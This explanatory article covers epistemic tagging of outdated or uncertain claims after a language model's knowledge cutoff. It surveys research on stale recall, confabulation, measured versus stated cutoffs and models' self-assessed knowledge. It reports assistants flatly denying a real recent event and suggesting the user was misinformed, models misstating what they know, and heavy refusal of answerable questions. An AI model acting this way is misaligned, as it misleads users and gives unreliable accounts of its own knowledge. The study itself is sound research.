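# Epistemic tagging: marking uncertain and possibly outdated claims after a language model's knowledge cutoff

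## What goes wrong after the cutoff and what a tag is

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from text that ends on some date, called its knowledge cutoff. When asked about the world after that date, it may give an outdated answer or make one up, with no sign that anything is wrong. Epistemic tagging is one response. An epistemic tag is a mark on a claim that shows how likely it is to be correct, the date as of which it held, or its source. Readers or software can then pick out the claims that need checking before anyone relies on them.

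### Why a model's knowledge stops

Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts its training text well. The developer then freezes them and releases the model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says in its help pages that its models learn from data up to a certain point and that their responses leave out later events, though a search tool can fetch newer material. A developer could in principle keep training a released model on each week's news. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) says major updates are rare because further training of a large model is often impractical and because new material can damage what the model learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Most developers publish a date for the end of the training data, the stated cutoff, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats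 it as a notice to users rather than a guarantee. The measured cutoff, the date after which the model's scores on dated questions drop sharply, can differ from the stated one by some months.

Some questions are about events that happened after the cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues collected 1,713 such questions from news reports, including who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. A model whose data ends in 2023 has no information about the shooting, but the date in the question shows that it happened after the cutoff. Other questions are about facts that have since changed, and these often contain no such clue. "Who is the Pope?" is worded the same in any year, and the training text contains the old answer many times.

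*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) says a fact has drifted if *a*(*q*, τ) ≠ *a*(*q*, now), where *a*(*q*, *t*) is the correct answer to question *q* at time *t* and τ is the last date in the model's training data. For example, if a model's data ends in mid-2024 and a user asks in June 2025 who the pope is, *a*(Pope, τ) is Francis and *a*(Pope, now) is Leo XIV, so the fact has drifted. It would not have drifted for a model with data to the end of May 2025, so drift depends on the model as well as on the world.

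The harm from drifted facts can be hard to spot because a model may use them in reasoning about something else. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older and less protective American thresholds. Fifteen micrograms had been the European Union's biological limit since February 2024, about four months after the model's measured cutoff. The answer contained no hint that its information might be out of date, and the user, who had not asked what the limit was, had no particular reason to look it up.

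### Stale recall, confabulation and false denial

Between late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters put the same news questions to several AI assistants, including "Who is the Pope?" According to The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says*, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that the Pope was Francis, although he had died and his successor was already in office. This is stale recall, an answer that was correct during training but has since become false. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* gives two more cases from the same study, in which assistants named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him, and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had taken over.

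If an assistant had answered "Pius XIII", that would have been confabulation, an invented answer that was never correct. A confabulated answer can still name a real person. Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat who coached the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, and it named Bilić, who appears nowhere in the club's recorded list of coaches. They object that existing taxonomies of model error class both outdated and confabulated answers as "factual fabrication". In the news study, the European Broadcasting Union, or EBU (2025), likewise combined invented details and outdated information in its finding that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems. Tagging needs to distinguish the two because adding a date corrects only outdated answers. Francis was Pope in 2024, so dating that answer makes it true, but no date would make the answer about NK Lokomotiva true.

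False denial means treating a true recent fact as false or invented because the model has not seen it, often after the user has supplied the correct information. On January 3, 2026, US forces struck Venezuela, and President Trump announced that they had captured President Nicolás Maduro and flown him out of the country (Fortune, 2026). Hours later, WIRED asked several assistants about it, and ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. Its underlying model had a cutoff of September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The cutoff explains only part of the failure, because two days later ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. CJR worries that a confident denial may persuade a well-informed user that someone has misled them. A stale answer about the Pope does less of this damage because it doesn't contradict what the user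 has just said.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) measured how often each error occurs on 18 recurring facts, such as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics. Base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into assistants, gave the current answer to 4% of the prompts, a real but older answer to 81% and an invented one to 15%, and never declined to answer. The test counted an answer as current if it was still right at the end of the training data, so most of the answers were already out of date by the standard of the model's own data. Chat assistants may well behave differently.

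Training text covers many years, so a long-serving or much-discussed predecessor can crowd out a recent successor. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases in which a model names the former office-holder under an ordinary prompt but the newer one when the prompt refers to the time. Its test set includes only cases with this pattern, so it shows that they exist but not how common they are among all stale answers. These cases make it risky to tag an answer with the model's cutoff date. Llama-2's data ran to September 2022, but when asked who coached Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel, who had left the club in 2020. Tagging that answer "as of September 2022" would have been false.

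### What a tag contains

Tags differ in what they tell the reader. A confidence tag gives the likelihood that a claim is correct. A recency tag gives the date as of which the claim held, or warns that it may have changed since. A source tag gives the claim's origin, for instance the model's memory, a retrieved document or something the user typed earlier. Any of these can take the form of a phrase in the sentence, a number, or a structured label that software can read. Suppose the model with data to mid-2024 answers the question about the Pope in June 2025:

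| Kind of answer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Untagged | The Pope is Francis. |
| Vaguely hedged | The Pope is Francis, though I could be mistaken. |
| Precisely tagged, as a phrase | The Pope is Francis, going by training data that ends in mid-2024; check whether there has been an election since. |
| Precisely tagged, as a label | Pope: Francis (as of: mid-2024; source: model memory; chance that it still holds: 80%) |

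The vague hedge could just as well be added to "Paris is the capital of France". Any claim might be wrong, so the hedge doesn't help the reader decide what to look up. The precise versions name the risk, an election after mid-2024, which the reader can check with a search in a minute.

All four rows contain the same wrong name. The sentence "as of mid-2024 the Pope was Francis" is true, but the user asked about June 2025, and for that date the answer is wrong with or without the tag. In the Venezuelan case, Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, told WIRED that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025", which CJR grants is technically accurate. But the same reply also falsely stated, without a recency tag, that no invasion had taken place, and it suggested that the user had picked up misinformation.

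Much of the research literature studies how models express confidence but tends to leave out dates. It usually calls these expressions "epistemic markers", meaning words such as "probably" or "almost certain". *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) defines a marker's value as the share of correct answers among all those in which a given model uses the marker on a given dataset. If 60 of 100 answers with "probably" are right, "probably" has a value of 60% for that model on that dataset. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a model to extract hedges from answers, but its instructions exclude any phrase that mentions a date or a knowledge base, so "As of my last update in 2024" would not be counted. This exclusion makes sense for a study of confidence, but it means that findings about hedges may not apply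 to recency tags.

*Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) gives each claim a structured label made up of a confidence between 0 and 1 and one of four source tags (model memory, retrieved, inferred, or told by the user). Software assigns the source tag by recording which route produced the claim, so the model does not have to identify the source itself. A fixed table then determines the wording from the confidence and the source tag. A claim from memory is stated plainly at a confidence of 0.75 or more and weakly hedged between 0.40 and 0.75. Below 0.40, the program declines to answer, which is abstention rather than tagging because it withholds the claim. A claim that came from the user is never stated plainly, however high the confidence. Neither field holds a date, so an outdated claim recalled at 0.9, such as "The Pope is Francis", would appear without any qualification.

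### Where the expression comes from

"Epistemic tagging" is not an established technical term. It most resembles the "epistemic status" that bloggers put above an essay to tell readers how seriously to take it. The oldest clear example is *Epistemic State* (muflax, 2011). The pseudonymous blogger had changed his mind about some old posts and did not want to delete them, but feared that readers would take them for his present views, so he labelled each one with whether he still believed it. The early labels dealt with text that its writer might no longer believe, a problem close to stale recall.

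The essayist Gwern, in *About This Website*, adopted the idea under the name "confidence tags" and replaced muflax's degrees of belief with a fixed scale of eight terms, from "certain" through "possible" to "impossible". Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, used free text instead. Maggie Appleton lists examples of his on her website, from "total conjecture" upwards, and notes that a good status covers how the author came to know something and how much effort went into it, as well as how sure the author is.

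When Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status* proposed a standard field for epistemic statuses on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called quanticle complained that authors used free-text statuses to show off their wit, and said he ignored them most of the time. He wanted a short fixed list so that readers could compare statuses across posts and software could filter them. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, objected that a fixed list loses nuance and forces authors to pick an option that is slightly wrong. Anyone who designs tags for a language model also has to choose between free text and fixed labels. But a blogger's notice covers a whole essay, whereas a model's answer may mix ten solid claims with one that went out of date last month, and a single notice at the top wouldn't show readers which one.

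Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) propose tagging a model's output passage by passage in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. They separate uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge from the uncertainty of open-ended text. A model that is unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks knowledge, because only one country is right, whereas being unsure after "Vänern is" means little, because many continuations are fine. To find missing knowledge, they compare a small model with a much larger one from the same family. Where the small model is unsure and the large one is certain, they treat the small model as lacking knowledge, and they train a simple classifier to predict such places from the small model's internal activity alone. They suggest that tagging these places could be a first step, after which a program might highlight them, generate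 the words again, or use them for further training.

The method detects facts that the large model learned and the small one did not, so it misses outdated facts that both learned. Large and small models in the same family share their training data. If both learned that Francis is Pope, both give that answer with high confidence, and the comparison finds nothing to tag.

### From the signal to the reader

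Every version of the idea is meant to work in the same three steps. Something in or around the model detects that a claim is risky, the model or the surrounding software emits a tag, and a person or a program acts on it. One assistant in the Venezuelan test completed all three. According to WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Anthropic's Claude first answered that the event had not happened as of its knowledge cutoff in January 2025. It then searched the web, listed ten news sources and gave a correct summary. Without the search, the user would have had only an answer that was current to January 2025, which is still better than ChatGPT's flat denial but would not have settled whether the event had happened since.

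Tags are unreliable when the confidence estimates behind them are poor. Cochinescu tested his scheme on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with two ways of estimating confidence. One averaged the probabilities the model had assigned to the words of its answer; the other asked the question repeatedly and measured how often the answers agreed. He scored how well each estimate separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. Agreement between answers scored 0.66. Word probabilities scored 0.41, slightly worse than chance, so those tags tended to express more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. The exact values deserve little weight, because this was a single-author study with 60 constructed facts and several of the checks he had fixed in advance failed. But the wording rules were the same in both cases, so the quality of the tags still depended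 on the confidence estimate.

Even a good tag leaves the claim as it was. For this reason a tagging method has three separate outcomes, and an improvement in one need not bring an improvement in the others:

- the accuracy of the claims, meaning the share that are correct, tagged or not;
- the rate of unqualified false assertions, meaning wrong claims stated with no tag;
- the errors the reader ends up with after reading, checking or ignoring the tags.

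Suppose that 20 of 100 claims are outdated and the other 80 are correct. Tagging 80% of the outdated claims and 10% of the correct ones marks 16 outdated claims and 8 correct ones, 24 in all. Tagging those 8 is over-flagging, which means tagging or rejecting correct claims. Of the 76 untagged claims, 4 are outdated.

| | No tags | This tag | A tag on every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims out of 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
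| Tagged claims (wrong ones among them) | 0 | 24 (16) | 100 (20) |
| Untagged claims (wrong ones among them) | 100 (20) | 76 (4) | 0 |
| Unqualified false assertions | 20 | 4 | 0 |

Tagging does not change overall accuracy, but it lowers the risk of relying on an untagged claim from 20% to about 5%. A tagged claim is wrong two times out of three. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove correct, so a tag of "about 33% likely to be correct" would be calibrated. Tags also make checking more efficient, since looking up the 24 tagged claims uncovers 16 errors, while looking up 24 claims at random would uncover about 5.

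A reader's final beliefs depend on how they handle the tagged claims. A reader who checks every tagged claim, and finds the right answer each time, is left with 4 errors. One who checks half of them is left with about 12, and one who ignores the tags still has all 20. A reader who rejects every tagged claim without checking is also left with only 4 errors, but loses 8 true beliefs. Experiments with real readers are needed to find out which behavior is typical.

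The benefit also depends on how many claims were outdated to begin with. Let *p* be that share, *h* the share of outdated claims that the tag catches and *f* the share of sound claims that it marks by mistake. The risk that an untagged claim is wrong is then

*p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

With the figures above, this gives 0.04 / 0.76, or about 5%. If the same tag is applied to 1,000 claims about more stable subjects, of which only 20 are outdated, it still catches 16 of these. But it also marks 98 sound claims, so 86% of the tags are false alarms. A reader who checks a few tagged claims and finds nothing wrong may reasonably stop checking.

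If the tag falls on sound and outdated claims at the same rate, so that *h* equals *f*, the formula reduces to *p*, so an untagged claim is as likely to be wrong as it was before tagging. At the extreme, every claim is tagged, and a tagged claim is wrong 20% of the time, the same rate as with no tags. A developer who tracked only the number of unqualified false assertions could bring it to zero, the best possible score, by attaching "this may be out of date" to every sentence, but the reader would still have 100 claims to check.

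## How well models know where their knowledge ends

A recency tag depends on two dates. The first is the end of the model's knowledge, which the tag states, as in "as of mid-2024 the Pope was Francis". The second is today's date, which shows how long the fact has had to change since then. A model that places the end of its knowledge too late will put a false date on outdated facts, and placing it too early will lead it to disclaim facts it has right. A model that assumes no time has passed since its training data ended has no reason to add a tag.

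### Why the cutoff has no single value

The finding that one date cannot describe a model's knowledge comes from *Dated Data*, by Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024). They gave each source of training text, such as Wikipedia, its own effective cutoff, the date of the version that the model matches best. They found this date using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Low perplexity means the text is familiar. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and computed a model's perplexity on the opening of each version. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

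Models trained on the Pile, a public collection with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, best matched Wikipedia versions from that month. RedPajama best matched versions from mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. When Cheng and colleagues searched that data, they found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages whose new editions contain much old text, and the duplicate filters had missed copies with trivial differences. The team could check this only because the data was public. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), from Ai2, the institute that makes the open model OLMo, quotes a member of the team as saying that they ran the same analysis on closed models but could not verify the results.

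RedPajama's effective cutoff of 2019 means that older versions of documents outnumber newer ones in its training data, though it may still have learned something from 2022. The same imbalance can lead a model to name a former coach instead of the current one.

Coverage also thins out before it ends, probably because people keep writing about a month for years afterwards, and a model trained soon after that month sees only the earliest of that writing. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan et al., 2026) measures this decline in recent models. It uses 9,000 four-option questions on Chinese and American markets, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, and fits each model's monthly accuracy with a high level, a linear decline and a low level. It treats the first month at the low level as the cutoff. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 began to decline in October 2025 and reached its low level in June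 2026, so one could defend any date in those eight months as its cutoff. Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, fell from its high level to its low level in three months.

The date also varies by subject. Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in March 2026 on market price movements, in June on industries and supply chains, and in August on economic and policy news, though the August figure is at the limit of what the test could detect. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached its low level in March 2026 on English questions about the American market and in June on Chinese questions about the Chinese market. Its English answers were ten percentage points more accurate overall, so better coverage of a subject does not guarantee more recent coverage.

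Training also happens in stages, and each stage can bring in newer text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested which year OLMo 2 treats as the present after different stages. The test compared the probability of "was" with that of "is" or "will" after openings such as "In 2022 there". The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable than the past ones. For the smaller OLMo 2 model, that year was 2021 after a first stage of training on general web text and 2023 after a second stage on a smaller, curated collection.

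A stated cutoff may cover only the first, largest body of training text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that developers later train on users' preferences between answers, which can add a little newer information. It gives a possible example from GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023. Asked when Biden met Xi in 2023, the model replied that there was no record of a meeting. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered correctly that they met on November 15. The model may have guessed, because the press had discussed the visit in October. GPT-6 Astra is a clearer case. OpenAI states a cutoff of April 30, 2026, but according to Li and colleagues, it also discloses that it collected some of the training data as late as August.

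### Stated and measured cutoffs

Pęzik and colleagues asked 35 models their 1,713 news questions, about seven for each week, and told them to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. A separate model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer, and its scores closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions. The team then ran a changepoint algorithm, which splits the date-ordered scores wherever their average shifts and applies a penalty for each split to avoid reacting to noise. The number of splits isn't fixed in advance, so the method can find more than one cutoff in the same model.

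It found a fairly clear cutoff for xAI's Grok-4, whose average score held at 1.67 until November 2024, the stated cutoff, and fell over the following weeks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops. It averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, then 0.93 until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The stated cutoff of January 2025 fits the second drop well, but users can't infer the first from it. Many other models had two partial cutoffs, and one had three.

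In Pęzik and colleagues' results, at least eleven models from nine developers have their first drop on either February 19 or February 26, 2023. They suggest that the partial cutoffs may mark separate phases of training, but nine companies are unlikely to have finished a phase in the same eight days. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the web text that all nine collected, would explain the coincidence better.

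Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions in its first period, 47% in the second and 95% in the third, and a refusal earns no credit. A model that has learned to decline questions about events after some date will therefore score as if its training data lacked those events, even if the data covered them. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their main test by making the model choose one of the four options.

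| Model | Stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Measured cutoff | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 | Pęzik and colleagues |
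| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | not tested | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | not tested | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | not tested | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | not tested | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

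Stated cutoffs are sometimes too late and sometimes too early. The knowledge of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, ended ten months before its stated cutoff, while that of GPT-5.6 Sol did not fall to its low level until some months after its stated cutoff. Anthropic publishes two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the training data. The measured cutoff matches the earlier date, but the estimate is imprecise. When Li and colleagues repeated it on random resamples of their questions, the middle 90% of the dates ran from July 2024 to April 2025.

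Whether it is worse to date the end of a model's knowledge too early or too late depends on the use. Researchers who test a model's forecasts on past events want the latest date its knowledge could reach, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* advises them to leave a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff. A recency tag needs a margin before the cutoff, because its reader wants to know how long the coverage stayed good. For Claude Haiku 5.5, that date would be October 2025, when coverage began to decline, rather than June 2026.

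### Whether claims of knowledge follow knowledge

A developer can find a model's cutoff by asking it thousands of dated questions, but a model writing a tag mid-answer has to rely on its own sense of whether it knows the fact. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, FinDendro, to compare these two ways of judging what a model knows. They were concerned with backtesting, in which analysts ask a model to predict past prices and check its accuracy. A backtest is worthless if the model already knows the prices, and some analysts rely on the model to say whether it does.

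FinDendro contains 2,226 facts about the American economy, dated from 1999 to 2026. Of these, 1,353 are monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 are month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 are monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The correct answer is always the figure published at the time, before later revisions. For each fact Qian and colleagues wrote four prompts:

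- A value question asks, for example, what US inflation was in June 2023, and offers 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%.
- A recall question offers each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess. The model picks one of the eight options, so a single letter gives both its answer and its claim.
- A prediction question has the same structure but asks the model to predict the figure and to say whether it already knows the outcome.
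- A dated prediction question adds an instruction to assume that today is the last day of the previous month, in this case May 31, 2023.

A model can do well on such questions without remembering anything. Many figures barely move from month to month, so repeating last month's value would have given the right option for 47% of the numerical facts. Qian and colleagues leave those out when they score knowledge, and 1,007 remain. For the Federal Reserve, "unchanged" is correct in 78% of months. They therefore compute accuracy separately for rises, cuts and months without a change, and average the three, so that always answering "unchanged" earns one third. The two groups make up 1,340 controlled facts, on which pure guessing would score

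(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27.

To find where knowledge ends, they take the model's accuracy on the years 2015 to 2020, *B*, and the chance level, *C*, and set a threshold halfway between them:

*T* = *C* + ½(*B* − *C*).

A model with 77% accuracy on those years would have a threshold of 52%. Its knowledge ends in the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above that threshold. Its claimed knowledge ends in the last quarter in which the share of facts it claims to know stays above half of its 2015–2020 level.

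| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the value question (controlled facts) | 76% | 54% | 50% | 43% |
| Claims to know (all 2,226 facts) | 38% | 28% | 20% | 48% |
| Correct where it claims to know | 95% | 65% | 83% | 58% |
| Correct where it says it does not know | 61% | 48% | 34% | 29% |
| Knowledge ends | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q1 2023 | Q2 2021 |
| Claims end | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q2 2023 | Q1 2023 |
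| Stated cutoff | September 2024 | none | October 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly, but the paper's breakdown by period implies that it claimed to know only about 45% of them. The paper's overall figure of 38% isn't directly comparable with the 76%, because it covers the full sample, including the easy facts that the controls removed. The 76% includes some lucky guesses, so the gap between what GPT-5 knew and what it claimed to know is somewhat smaller, but still large. When GPT-5 said it did not know a fact, it picked the right value on the separate value question 61% of the time, more than twice the rate of guessing.

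That 61% combines two very different periods. GPT-5's knowledge ends in the third quarter of 2024. It disclaimed 46% of the controlled facts from up to that point and was right on 75% of those. It disclaimed all 231 facts from after that point, and its accuracy on them was 33%, not far above chance. Disclaiming every later fact is an excellent result for tagging claims from beyond the cutoff. DeepSeek-V3.2 disclaimed 96% of the facts from after its own measured cutoff, and GPT-4o disclaimed 97%.

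The drawback is over-flagging. In the same breakdown, GPT-5 added a disclaimer to about four in ten of the earlier facts it answered correctly. A reader who saw "I do not know this value" could not tell whether the figure came from after the cutoff or was one of the many that GPT-5 had right.

Llama-3.3-70B erred the other way, overestimating how recent its knowledge was. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. It still claimed to know 22% of the facts after its measured cutoff, so a tag based on the model's own claims would be missing from many answers that were little better than guesses. The seven-quarter gap is fairly robust, since a looser threshold leaves it at six or seven quarters, but the same change increases GPT-4o's gap from one quarter to six.

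Llama's claims may reflect its general knowledge of the world rather than its knowledge of economic figures, since the same model did well on the news questions of Pęzik and colleagues until February 2023, about when its claims in FinDendro end. If so, the model roughly estimates where its training text ends and applies that estimate even to subjects where it learned little about the later years.

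Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period, so that age could not explain the difference, and found that all four models were more accurate on facts they claimed to know than on the rest. The advantage ranged from 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 39 for GPT-4o. Claimed knowledge and accuracy differed mainly on exact numbers. GPT-5 chose the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices, whereas claims and accuracy were close for the Federal Reserve's decisions.

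GPT-5 said that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then correctly "guessed" 55.51 from four candidates. Picking a price from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, and a person who recognised the right one might also hesitate to say that they knew it. The disclaimer is therefore fairly reasonable for a reader who wants to know whether to look the price up, though it is a problem for an analyst who needs to rule out any trace of the answer in the model.

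FinDendro covers one economy, and its claims are multiple-choice options rather than sentences a model would write for a user. Its main results come from four frontier models, each asked every question once, and all four now have successors. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, behaved quite differently. They claimed knowledge of about 70% of the facts, with an accuracy of 36% to 37%.

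Some evidence suggests that newer models also disclaim much of what they know. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 1,800 questions about January to September 2026. When it had to answer, it chose correctly 53.8% of the time. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 38% of the answers. The estimate would be lower if it could sometimes rule out an option or two. When the prompt allowed "IDK" (I don't know), Astra chose it 96.4% of the time, and it was right on 98.4% of the few questions it answered. This test too is multiple-choice and limited to finance.

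### Telling a model to answer as of a past date

When GPT-5 was told to assume a past date, it claimed to know the outcome of prediction questions in 1% of cases, down from 39% on the same questions without the date. Its accuracy barely changed, going from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero and GPT-4o's from 33% to 4%, also with hardly any change in accuracy, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 37% to 46%.

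A date in the prompt changes which claim fits the conversation, but it removes nothing from the model's parameters. Nobody could have known June's inflation figure on May 31, 2023, so a model instructed to answer as of that date picks "I do not know the outcome". The instruction doesn't indicate which figure to give, so the model is still most likely to choose the one it saw in training. Within its period of knowledge, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. Its accuracy on the same kind of question fell to 39% after its measured cutoff, when it really was predicting.

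Other prompts are better at keeping models from using later knowledge, but none is reliable. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told models to act as if they had an earlier cutoff, then asked questions whose answers depended indirectly on later events. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly without the instruction. With a plain instruction, GPT-4o gave the answer appropriate to the earlier date 50.5% of the time. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut this to 25.1%, perhaps because the model's reasoning brought up the later events it was supposed to ignore. The rate was 66.4% when the model was instead told to first restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their years, in a sentence each.

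A model's statement that it lacks a fact can therefore depend as much on the date in its prompt as on what it learned in training. In the Biden–Xi exchange, which may be an example from ordinary use, GPT-4o denied having any record of the meeting until it received a later cutoff.

### How a model misjudges its own cutoff

A model has no direct record of when its training text ends and has to infer the date from the text, which is mostly about earlier years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested OLMo 2, before it had any training as an assistant, with prompts such as "The year is". The model's average answer lay between 2011 and 2016, depending on its size and stage of training, although its data ran to 2023. In its two training collections, the years that most often followed the word "In" were 2008 and 2010.

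Fine-tuning on example conversations changed this. The conversations mentioned 2023 more than any other year, and after training on them, both sizes of OLMo 2 gave 2023 on every prompt. Later training stages hardly changed the answer. The year an assistant states thus seems to come largely from a fairly small set of examples, and it will be wrong if those examples are old or come from somewhere else.

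When asked for its knowledge cutoff, gpt-oss-120b answers September 2021, which is two years before its measured cutoff and almost three years before the one OpenAI states. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained the model to be very cautious about its knowledge, or that the model is poor at assessing itself. But September 2021 is also the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and the open model OpenChat 3.5 gives the same date. Copies of ChatGPT's replies are common on the web, so newer models could have learned the date from them. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

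Even when a model states its cutoff correctly, it can be repeating a memorised line. Llama-3.3-70B gives its cutoff as December 2023, the same date Meta gives, but its knowledge of economic figures ends two and a half years earlier, so a tag with that date would be too late for them.

### When the model is not told today's date

By default, a model tends to assume that the present is roughly when its training data ends. In the verb-tense test, the current year implied by 13 base models was on average 0.85 years from the end of their training data. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues missed the same dates by 2.71 years, but the comparison is slightly unfair because they designed it to find the dominant version of a source rather than the last date in the data. After fine-tuning, both the year implied by the tense and the year the model gives when asked are within about a year of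 the end of the data.

People use a model for months or years after its knowledge cutoff. A model that still assumes it is mid-2024 in June 2025 has no reason to add a date to its answer about the Pope. The same assumption makes false denials more likely, because an event that the user dates to 2025 appears to be in the future.

Developers can supply the date in a system prompt, the instructions that software places before the conversation. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested this with 351 target years. The model stated the supplied year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7% of cases. Fine-tuning on text with shifted years corrected the tense in only one of eight models. The researchers traced the models' internal activity and found that models choose tense much as they recall a stored fact, which a line in the prompt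 does not overwrite. They found no consistent pathway behind the stated year.

A model may therefore report correctly that it is 2026 and still write about 2025 as though it were yet to come.

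## Telling which facts have changed since training

A model with training data to mid-2024 may recall the outdated fact that Francis is Pope about as firmly as it recalls the capital of France. Low confidence shows that a model learned something badly, so it is a poor way to detect outdated facts, which the model often learned well. Researchers have therefore looked for other signals, mainly in a model's internal activity and in how often facts of a given kind usually change.

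### Why confidence checks miss stale recall

Cochinescu compared two common confidence checks, one based on the probabilities a model assigns to tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on agreement between repeated answers. A model that puts 95% on "Francis" is confident. If it spreads the probability over many names, the answer has high entropy, the usual measure of such spread. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) describes a variant called P(True), in which the model reads a finished statement and software measures the probability the model assigns to its being true.

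Semantic entropy, a well-known version of the agreement check, groups answers that mean the same thing before measuring agreement. Researchers with access to the model's activations (the numbers each layer computes while processing text) can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether an answer is correct.

The outdated answer about the Pope can pass all of these checks. The model gives "Francis" a high probability and repeats it every time. A probe trained to recognise correct answers will probably classify it as correct too, because the model has correctly recalled its training text.

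Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts wrong answers by which checks could catch them. The name comes from the initials of his four types:

| | The answer varies between samples | The answer is the same every time |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: repeated sampling can catch it | Entrenched: neither check can catch it |
| Low token probability | Confabulation: both checks can catch it | Knotted: token probabilities can catch it |

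"Drift" in this table means variation between samples, not change over time. A firmly learned fact that has since changed fits the entrenched type, although Chauhan did not test changed facts separately. His remedy for entrenched errors is to have a second model, from a different developer, judge the answer. This can catch a misconception the judge doesn't share, but it won't catch an outdated answer about who is pope if the judge's training data also ends before the new pope's election.

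The problem may be worse in more capable models. Chauhan scored each check by its AUROC, which in his tests is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks less confident than a randomly chosen right one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the best check of each type scored between 0.79 and 0.84 for the small model Llama-3-8B, but between 0.63 and 0.68 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chauhan takes this as a sign that the remaining errors in stronger models are more often confident and repeated.

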